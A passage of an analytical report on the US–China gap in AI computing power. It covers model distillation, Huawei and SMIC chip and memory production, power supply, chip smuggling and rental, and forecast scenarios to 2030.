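A rival can distil only from models it can access. Epoch AI notes that leading developers could reserve their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. If a developer withholds each model for six months, a rival that depends on distillation falls up to six months further behind, and the lag keeps growing only if the developer withholds each new model for longer than the last.

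Those six months could matter more once AI does most of the research, because the developer could use the withheld model to help build its successor. Epoch AI expects this to widen the gap in ability even if the compute gap stays the same. In April 2026, however, it described the gains so far as noticeable at most.

A developer that keeps a model private, though, earns nothing from it towards the next data centre, and Lambert does not expect any leading laboratory to stop selling access soon. Withholding models would also prevent distillation only if every leading US developer did it, since a laboratory needs just one good model to distil from. That model may not have to be American, because Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to use instead of Claude or GPT. Open-weight models would help weaker Chinese laboratories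 catch up with stronger ones, but they could not pass on abilities that exist only in a private American model.

Access to American models also helps Chinese laboratories do the research itself. According to the US agencies, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and analyse its own software. As long as US companies sell models that can do AI research, Chinese laboratories can rent automated researchers without owning the chips that run them, although they still need their own chips for experiments.

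## How much computing power China can build for itself

Copying has helped Chinese laboratories stay within months of American ones, but they still need chips for experiments and reinforcement learning. These can come from Chinese factories or from abroad (covered in the next section), and premise 1 holds only if the controls limit both sources. Huawei produces about four-fifths of China's home-made AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because each Nvidia chip is much more powerful, Huawei's output would provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

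An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese factories have trouble making either, and memory is currently the bigger constraint on Huawei.

### Wafers and yields

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) makes logic dies for Huawei and for many of its Chinese competitors. SMIC is China's only contract chipmaker with a process in the 7-nanometre class, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). Chipmakers name processes in nanometres, and a lower number generally means smaller, more densely packed transistors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process used for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, fits about 224 million.

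SMIC cannot buy the machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light. It uses deep ultraviolet light instead, whose wavelength is too long to print the finest lines in one exposure. SMIC therefore splits the pattern across several exposures and has to align them almost perfectly. The extra steps take up machine time and create more chances for a defect. Epoch expects SMIC to get no further than a 5-nanometre equivalent before the end of the decade. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports on a teardown of a phone processor made with SMIC's best process. Transistor density had improved, but the processor was still much less efficient than foreign ones.

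Defects matter more for AI chips than for phone chips because AI chips are larger. If defects fall at random, the share of working dies, called the yield, is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch gives an example in which 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. With the same defect density, the yield would be 35 percent for a die of 400 square millimetres and 18 percent for one of 665. This probably explains a choice Huawei made for its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, which has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres. Its predecessor, the 910C, had two of about 665, many of them reportedly made by TSMC.

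Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity differ widely. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that it would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. (A wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts dies.) TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that puts China's total advanced output at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably also per month. Part of the difference may be that SemiAnalysis forecast capacity while Nikkei reported output.

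Even the lower figure would be enough for far more chips than Huawei is making. A standard wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. At a yield of 35 percent, about 50 work, enough for 25 Ascend 950s. If Huawei had all 20,000 wafers a month, it could make 6 million chips a year, before losses in packaging. But SMIC also makes phone processors and has other customers, and James reports that its factories ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider the shortage of this capacity a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than chip design. They may be right about the smaller designers even if Huawei runs out of memory first.

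According to the Nikkei report, China wants to reach 100,000 advanced wafers within one to two years and to add another 500,000 by 2030. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) names SMIC, its competitor Hua Hong and several companies linked to Huawei among those expanding. They will need many more immersion lithography machines, which print through a layer of water to get finer detail. According to Shilov's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026*, neither SMEE nor SiCarrier, the Chinese firms developing these machines, has delivered a commercial one, and either would need years to increase production once it did. Foreign suppliers cannot quickly make more of them either. The 2030 target therefore depends heavily on equipment that the US is pressing its allies not to sell.

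### High-bandwidth memory

The 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with the fastest memory, needs two logic dies and four stacks of HBM. Each stack is eight or twelve memory dies high, so one chip uses 32 to 48 memory dies. Taller stacks are also more likely to fail, because one defective layer ruins the whole stack. If each layer has a 95 percent chance of being sound, 66 percent of eight-layer stacks will work, compared with 54 percent of twelve-layer stacks.

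China has ample factory capacity for ordinary memory. Its largest memory maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), will be able to process 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, almost as many as Micron's 375,000, according to a Citrini Research analysis reported by TweakTown (2026). CXMT builds a factory's clean rooms in about 12 months, while its competitors take 21 to 24. It also has money to expand. It reported third-quarter revenue of 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), about seven times that of a year earlier (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). But most of its wafers become memory for phones and computers. According to the forecasts Epoch uses, CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

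Recent news suggests that even the first of these figures may be optimistic. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relays a Reuters report from late October that CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, a recent type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), within two months. Only 20 to 30 percent of its output was usable, compared with about 70 percent at the market leader, SK Hynix. In tests, the product performed more like the previous generation. Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised their chip prices by 20 to 50 percent in September as memory costs rose. On 25 November, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it.

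Huawei has kept production up with foreign memory and with chips that don't need HBM. Chinese firms collected about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's output for the year breaks down as follows:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
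| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of these chips are 950PRs, which have no true HBM. The 950PR's memory moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second, half as much as the older 910C's. That is acceptable for reading a long prompt, where the chip does many calculations on each piece of data, but it slows down writing the answer, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights again for every word. Automated researchers and models in reinforcement learning both write a great deal, so the 950PR is less suited to AI research than you would expect from its calculating speed.

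The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is hard to reconcile with Downing's report. If CXMT and XMC supplied none of that memory, Huawei's total for 2026 would fall by about a seventh, to a little over 3 percent of Nvidia's.

### Competing estimates

The estimate of Huawei's output that Feith cited to the Senate is IFP's, from October 2025. It puts Huawei's 2026 output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or 0.9 to 2.3 percent of the US figure of 6.89 million. A B300-equivalent is the performance of one Nvidia B300, a Blackwell chip.

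Anthropic cites higher figures of 4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. They match the high case in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. That case assumes Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, far more than public estimates suggested and twice as many as in his median case. Anthropic therefore used the numbers most favorable to Huawei, which strengthens its case.

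| Estimate | Compares Huawei with | 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, cited by Feith | the US | 0.9–2.3% | not given |
| McGuire, median case | Nvidia | under 3% | 1% in 2027 |
| McGuire, high case | Nvidia | 4% | 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | Nvidia | under 4% | not given |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | Nvidia | about 0.5% | about 1% in 2028 |

The estimates differ partly because they use different units. AI chips can calculate with numbers of 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits reduces precision but increases speed, and Nvidia's newest chips speed up more than Huawei's do. IFP put American compute made in 2026 at 21 to 49 times China's, depending on whether it measured Blackwell chips at 8 bits or 4. At 4 bits, a B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion operations a second and an Ascend 950 performs 2 quadrillion, so it takes 6.75 Ascends to match one B300. On that basis,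 the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch's estimate equal about 159,000 B300s, the top of IFP's range, without counting the 910Cs.

The figure for Nvidia's output excludes the AI chips that Google and Amazon design, and the figure for Huawei's excludes chips from other Chinese designers such as Cambricon. Including those Chinese firms would raise the Chinese total by about a quarter, to just under 5 percent of Nvidia's output.

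Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire's high-end forecast was 800,000, which he described as double the highest public estimates, and Epoch now thinks Huawei made about that many. But much of that production used dies and memory from abroad, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can do alone.

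The highest estimate came from White House officials who approved sales of Nvidia's H200. They expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to a press report quoted in a letter by the House Select Committee on China (2025). Three million 910Cs would equal about 2.4 million of Nvidia's older H100s on paper, or about a tenth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2026. But each 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, or eight of the 16-gigabyte stacks in the Chinese stockpile. Three million would need 24 million stacks, nearly twice as many as Chinese firms had collected.

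Huawei's own expectations are lower. Epoch cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) says Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Dividing that revenue by the expected shipments gives an average of $8,000 a chip, well below the $20,000 that Epoch assumes for a 950DT. Either most of the chips will be cheaper versions, or Huawei will keep many for its own data centres, or it will sell fewer than 1.5 million. According to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026), Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September that supply could not keep up with demand.

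Chinese state media are more optimistic. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) describes advances in design, manufacturing and equipment, including new memory from CXMT, though the memory products it names are the slower kind. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) quotes observers who expect much greater breakthroughs over the next three years. SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter, but that includes sales of simpler chips such as power controllers, so it is weak evidence of the supply of AI processors.

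### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch multiplies two ratios to forecast what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing performance from each gigabyte, so the gap is nearly 200 to one. By 2028, CXMT's expansion narrows the first ratio to 11, but better Nvidia chips raise the second to 9, so the gap is still about 100 to one. Huawei would then make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s a year. The 2028 gap is 32 to one when measured by memory speed, which matters more for some work.

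More memory would help less and less. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as its domestic suppliers provided, which Epoch considers implausible, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

In Epoch's most optimistic scenario, China processes 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and devotes 30 percent of them to HBM. Huawei then makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That is more than half of what Nvidia is making in 2026, but only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch forecasts Nvidia will make in 2028.

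The expected gap between individual chips has already changed. McGuire expected Nvidia's best chip to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by late 2027, and Epoch gives 17.5 times for the same year. Epoch's figure matches the ratio between Nvidia's Rubin, at 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, and Huawei's Ascend 950. In September 2026 Huawei brought its next chip forward by three quarters. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) gives the first quarter of 2027 for the 960DT and the third for the 960PR. Huawei says each generation doubles performance, so a 960 that arrives on time would cut the ratio to about nine. But an earlier launch doesn't increase the supply of memory, so it may not lead to many more chips.

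Beyond 2030, Huawei is counting on a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks two or more layers of logic to fit more transistors into the same area. US controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. Huawei reports that its first partly folded phone chip is 54 percent denser than its predecessor. Large AI chips are much harder to make this way, because a stack fails if either layer has a defect, and larger dies are more likely to have one. In Epoch's example, about half of the stacks made from two phone-sized dies would work, but only about 1 percent of those made from two 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei plans its first folded Ascend for 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips made with a better process.

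If China had to rely on Huawei alone and the gap with Nvidia stayed at 25 to one, the simple model in the previous section would give a lag of about three and a half years. A gap of 100 to one would give five years. Both are far longer than the measured lag of three to ten months, partly because Chinese laboratories also use foreign chips.

### Linking more chips together

A developer can make up for weak chips by using more of them. In 2025 Huawei introduced the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks to work almost as one machine. Nvidia's comparable NVL72 links 72 chips in one rack. McGuire put the best American chips at about five times the performance of the 910C, so 72 of them equal about 360 Huawei chips, slightly fewer than a CloudMatrix contains. White House officials reportedly concluded that the two systems performed equally well. At 16-bit precision, where Nvidia's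 advantage is smaller, the CloudMatrix is about two-thirds faster.

Huawei's approach uses more electricity than Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a Huawei CloudMatrix draws about 560 kilowatts, nearly four times the roughly 145 kilowatts of an Nvidia Blackwell NVL72. Per unit of performance, the Huawei system uses 2.3 times as much power at 16 bits and about 3.6 times as much on McGuire's measure. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell, so Huawei's newer systems will have to improve by the same factor to keep the ratio the same.

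The successors to the CloudMatrix are much larger. Each total in the table is the number of chips in a system multiplied by the performance of one chip at 4 bits. Totals for systems using the Ascend 960 depend on that chip doubling the performance of the 950, as Huawei plans.

| System | Planned date | Chips | Quintillion operations a second | Rubin racks with equal performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
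| Nvidia NVL72 (B300) | shipping | 72 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | second half of 2026 | 72 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | end of 2026 | 8,192 | 16.4 | 6.5 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 SuperPoD | end of 2027 | 15,488 | 62 | 25 |

An Atlas 950 is far more powerful than one Nvidia rack, but on paper 468 of Nvidia's Rubin chips match its 8,192 Ascend chips. Whether it reaches that performance in practice depends on the network. In an NVL72, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei cannot build such a network for thousands of chips, so it links 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a SuperPoD. Data from a distant chip passes through several shared connections, where it may have to wait. Programmers can keep most of the traffic local, and some models suit this arrangement well, especially those made of many small specialist parts that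 exchange short messages. Huawei doesn't publish measurements of how fast distant chips can communicate when the whole system is busy.

Using more chips also means more breakdowns. The chips in a training run work in step, so one failure can stop all of them until the operator restarts from the last saved copy. Suppose each chip, with its share of cables and switches, fails once every five years. A run on 10,000 B300s would then stop about every four and a half hours, and a run with the same performance on paper on 67,500 Ascend 950s would stop every 39 minutes. If each failure wasted ten minutes of work, the Nvidia cluster would lose about 4 percent of its time and the Huawei cluster about a quarter. Chinese engineers can reduce the loss with spare chips and faster restarts, but they face a harder problem than American engineers do.

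Software reduces performance further. A 910C has about 80 percent of the speed of an H100 on paper, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performs only 60 percent as well in practice, according to McGuire. If the Ascend 950's performance relative to Nvidia's chips also fell by a quarter, it would take nine of them, rather than 6.75, to match a B300. Epoch reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei's software could improve quickly as more Chinese laboratories use it and report problems, which is how Nvidia's got better, but Epoch still considers it years behind.

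Linking chips does not increase the number available. If Huawei put every Ascend 950 it made in 2026 into Atlas 950s, it could fill about 130 of them, or 39 if it used only the chips with HBM. McGuire calculated that Huawei could build about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027 in his high case, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 racks. At its September conference, Huawei also presented a design that would connect a million processors, two-thirds of its 2026 output. China could therefore give one or two laboratories a very large cluster, as Harithas expected, but it could not equip a whole industry this way.

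### Electricity

China has a large advantage in electricity. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) ranks China ahead of the US and its partners in energy, and identifies power supply and transmission as the core limits on building AI data centres outside China. Western grids also have to serve electric vehicles, electric heating and new factories, and developers wait a long time for permits and grid connections.

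A country needs both chips and power, and whichever is scarcer sets the limit:

usable compute = the smaller of (chips × performance per chip) and (power ÷ power per unit of performance)

Cheap power raises only the second term. It lets a Chinese operator run chips that would be uneconomic elsewhere and keep old ones in service longer, but once all the chips are running, more power stations add no compute. The saving is also modest. Including its share of networking and cooling, an Ascend might draw about 1.9 kilowatts, so its electricity would cost about $4,000 over four years of continuous use at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour. Halving the price of power would save $2,000 on a chip that may cost $20,000.

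China is far from running short of electricity for its AI chips. At 1.9 kilowatts each, the 1.5 million Ascend chips Huawei is making in 2026 need just under 3 gigawatts. China added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, mostly solar and wind. If the new plants average a quarter of their capacity, they supply about 107 gigawatts. A tenth of that would run 5.6 million Ascends, nearly four times Huawei's 2026 output. Local grids could run short sooner, since much of the new capacity is far from the cities.

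The US is much closer to the limit of its electricity supply. A Blackwell chip draws about 2.6 kilowatts with networking and cooling, so Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026 need at least 15 gigawatts. If 72 percent of them go to the US, in line with the American share of AI compute since 2022, American data centres will need about 11 gigawatts of additional power in a single year, not counting chips from Google and Amazon. If they can connect less than that, some chips will sit idle or go to countries with spare electricity.

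Each gigawatt of power the US lacks would idle about 385,000 Nvidia chips, or 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is more than Huawei's entire output for 2026. But a shortage would have to be extreme to close the gap between the US and China. If the US could power only half of its new chips, it would still add about nine times as much compute as Huawei makes, and it needs only 0.6 gigawatts to match Huawei's total.

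Aschenbrenner expected electricity to be the tighter limit, which now looks right for the US. His estimate of Huawei's cost disadvantage is also not far from Epoch's current ratio of 3.4. But he was wrong to expect Chinese factories to supply enough chips for the price to matter.

In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would make about 3 to 4.5 million chips, each with far more computing power than today's. Even if each used three times as much electricity as an Ascend does now, they would need 17 to 26 gigawatts, at most a quarter of the continuous supply that China added in 2024. China's surplus electricity would become useful much sooner if Chinese companies could get large numbers of foreign chips, because they could run them without waiting for new power stations.

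## Smuggled, rented and licensed chips, and the size of the gap

Chinese companies already use many foreign chips. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's computing power from all identifiable sources at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100. Chinese-designed chips supplied only about a third of that total.

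| Source | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 32% |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |

A second calculation for ChinaTalk started from the compute that Chinese models need and gave almost the same total. ChinaTalk still trusts the figure only to within an order of magnitude, and gives a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of the uncertainty is about rented and smuggled chips, which make up almost half of the total according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026).

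### Smuggled chips

The largest chip-smuggling indictment as of April 2026 concerns servers from the American company Supermicro. In March, US prosecutors charged a co-founder and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages suggest that prosecutors believe at least half of the servers did. As circumstantial evidence, Grunewald notes that the Bangkok firm that reportedly received the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity to run them, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

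Grunewald also relays a larger allegation from two people who know an executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation. They said she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how much of this overlaps with Megaspeed's own purchases.

Epoch added up the public smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025 and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly 90 percent of that total, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch then discounted the total for allegations that may be false and scaled it up for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that investigators have detected a quarter of the trade, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. Without the discount for false allegations, an 80 percent detection rate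 would imply about 350,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, and a 10 percent rate would imply 2.8 million.

Epoch also made an estimate from reports on China's grey market, multiplying the number of sellers by what each typically sells. Combining the two methods gives 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of the compute inside China and roughly what xAI, a leading US developer, had at the time. ChinaTalk's lower figure of 452,000 falls well within this range, but the two estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from a CNAS estimate for 2024 and Epoch modelled its grey-market calculation on the same study.

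The chip research firm SemiAnalysis believes the trade is larger. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, excluding models designed to comply with the export rules. If all of them were B200s, Blackwell chips that are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, at 2.6 kilowatts each, they would equal about 1.4 million H100s. If they were all H100s, at around 1.4 kilowatts each, there would be about 1.1 million. The firm's data run almost a year longer than Epoch's, which explains some of the difference, but it sells the detailed figures to subscribers, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

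Public trade statistics contain some evidence of smuggling. China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Part of the mismatch is normal, because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them. The figures also include ordinary servers that can be sold to China legally. But Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that servers reaching China through some Southeast Asian countries had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which only AI servers would explain. They put the value visible in 2026 trade statistics at $11 billion or more. If that money bought as much computing power per dollar as the Supermicro servers, it would amount to about 620,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Epoch's central estimate for all earlier years combined.

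Investigators tracing individual shipments have documented far less smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that traces illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total.

A smuggled chip matters most to the compounding-lead argument if a leading laboratory uses it. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald describes, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes this.

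### Rented chips

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Alibaba and Tencent have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and Chinese firms also rent in America and Europe. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 are available commercially. On these figures, Chinese companies use roughly a ninth of the market, which leaves plenty more to rent.

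Rented chips abroad are probably useful for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts this because data takes too long to travel to and from China. During training, the chips constantly exchange data inside the data centre, while the researchers in China only need to send instructions and read results. According to Anthropic, the *Financial Times* has reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asia on chips they could not import. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad may be a greater obstacle than the delay.

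Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to tell renting from smuggling. The Singapore company, which a Chinese games firm spun off in 2023, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025 and rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. Chng (2026), in *Jensen is out but Nvidia chips still hard to control*, puts its purchases at $4.8 billion or more. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals.

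When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. US officials suspect that some of the chips went to China. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one".

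If Nvidia is right, Epoch's total of public allegations falls by 111,000 H100-equivalents, or about two-fifths. The chips would still have served Chinese customers, but from abroad and mostly legally. Ten days before the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, Chng observed that nothing on the public record showed the company had broken any law. The listing is an administrative decision that doesn't require a conviction. It makes further purchases difficult but doesn't recover the chips Megaspeed already has.

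The November 2026 rule on remote access has had an effect well before its February 2027 deadline. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia has already told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have suspended loans. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nanos and colleagues also point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the US and use them from abroad.

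### Licensed chips

Most of the chips that Chinese firms bought legally are old or deliberately weakened. Almost half of ChinaTalk's estimated total of 460,000 H100-equivalents comes from 1.5 million H20s. Measuring H20s in H100-equivalents undervalues them because it leaves out the fast memory that makes them good at running trained models.

BIS began licensing the H200 case by case in January 2026. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the chip as just below the American frontier. Large sales could have made licensed chips the main source of Chinese compute, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Trump approved the sales, less than a third as many chips as Megaspeed bought. An H200 calculates no faster than an H100, so these chips add about 1.4 percent to ChinaTalk's total.

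Part of the present gap results from Chinese policy, which Beijing could reverse. Epoch AI notes that China restricted imports of the H20 after the US allowed its sale again in July 2025. Beijing has also been trying to reduce its dependence on American chips. IFP estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the US would acquire 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. If Washington approved the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip designed for China, the ratio would fall below four. A Chinese laboratory would pay about 20 percent more for a B30A cluster than an American one would pay for B300s of equal performance, but state subsidies could easily cover the difference.

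### Rhodium Group's scenarios

In December 2026 Rhodium Group estimated how US policy could change the compute gap between the US and China by 2030. It measured the gap as the ratio of compute installed in the US to all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they smuggle and rent.

In the first scenario, Trump takes a transactional approach. Chinese companies keep renting American compute, but through the large US cloud companies, where the government can monitor them. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, suppress smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Each scenario has two versions, depending on whether Chinese factories produce AI chips on a large scale.

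| US policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese output | 2030, strong Chinese output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Both scenarios assume that the US closes the unregulated channels. Rhodium considers a muddled policy between the two more likely, because Trump fears Chinese retaliation and his advisers disagree, but it gives no ratio for that path. The comparison also counts some chips by location and others by who uses them, so if ByteDance rented chips in Virginia, they could count towards both the American and the Chinese total.

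ChinaTalk's figures help explain why enforcement has such a large effect. The world has 20 million H100-equivalents, and if Americans could use all the ones Chinese firms don't, they would have about 6 times as many as Chinese firms. If Chinese firms also lost all their rented chips to Americans, the ratio would rise to 10. Enforcement can prevent further smuggling, though it cannot remove chips already smuggled into China.

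The ratios for 2030 are easier to compare if you turn them round. On the transactional path, China has 20 percent as much compute as the US with weak domestic output and 33 percent with strong output. Under strict enforcement it has 6 or 20 percent. Enforcement therefore costs China the equivalent of about 13 or 14 percent of American compute in either case, and success in Chinese factories adds about the same amount. (This assumes that the American total is the same in every scenario, and rounding makes the figures approximate.)

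In the simple model used earlier, where compute grows 2.5-fold a year and nobody copies anything, a steady ratio of 3 corresponds to a lag of 14 months, a ratio of 5 to 21 months and a ratio of 17 to 37 months. If strict enforcement itself pushed Chinese chipmakers from weak output to strong, the US would end the decade with a ratio of 5, the same as on the transactional path with weak Chinese output. Rhodium's figures don't show how likely that is.

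### Why the published ratios differ

People on the same side of the debate cite American advantages ranging from about fivefold to more than 40-fold. Most of these figures are compatible because they measure different things.

The smaller estimates usually count chips already in use. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the China analyst Dan Wang gives the US roughly seven times China's compute capacity, close to Rhodium's current figure of six and to Epoch's count of chips by location. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) uses nine to one and argues that as AI improves, this advantage will increasingly turn into more automated researchers and faster research. Anthropic cites a figure of 11, which is how many times the compute of China's AI sector the US would have if it tightened its restrictions, so it is comparable to Rhodium's 12 rather than its six.

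The largest ratios compare annual production. Huawei's output is 4 percent of Nvidia's, a ratio of 25 to one. The top of IFP's range for Huawei's production in 2026 is 2.3 percent of American production, or 43 to one. "Over 40 times" is therefore a fair summary of that estimate, but it excludes the foreign chips that Chinese laboratories use.

| Ratio | What it compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 8 | one leading Nvidia chip with one leading Huawei chip | Feith |
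| 6 | installed US compute with all compute Chinese firms can use | Rhodium Group |
| 7 | US and Chinese compute capacity | Freedom Frequency |
| 9 | US and Chinese AI compute | Parrack |
| 11 | US and Chinese access to compute, if the US tightens controls | Anthropic |
| 25 | Nvidia's and Huawei's production in 2026 | Anthropic |
| 31 | compute each country acquires in 2026, with no exports or smuggling | IFP |
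| over 40 | US and Huawei production in 2026 | IFP |

If China had to rely on its own factories, the ratio of installed chips would move toward the ratio of chip production. Suppose the US starts with seven units of compute and China with one. American compute grows 2.5-fold in a year, so the US adds 10.5 units. If China adds a twenty-fifth of that, it ends the year with 1.42 units to America's 17.5, a ratio of about 12. After a second year the ratio is nearly 18. Because so much of the world's compute is new, cutting off foreign supply would widen the gap quickly even if China kept every chip it already had.

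### The compute that counts for research

The compounding-lead argument depends on how much compute leading developers can use for AI research, which none of these ratios measures. To calculate the ratio between two laboratories from the national one, you have to know what share of its country's compute each laboratory controls and how much of that share it uses for research.

Suppose the US has seven times China's compute, the largest American laboratory controls 15 percent of the American total, and the largest Chinese laboratory controls 30 percent of China's. If both spend half their compute on research, the American laboratory has 3.5 times as much research compute. If the Chinese laboratory can spend only a third on research because it also has to serve customers, the ratio rises to just over five. These shares are invented, but modest changes in them matter as much as the difference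 between some of Rhodium's scenarios. Parrack also considers whether China could pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate, which would reduce the ratio.

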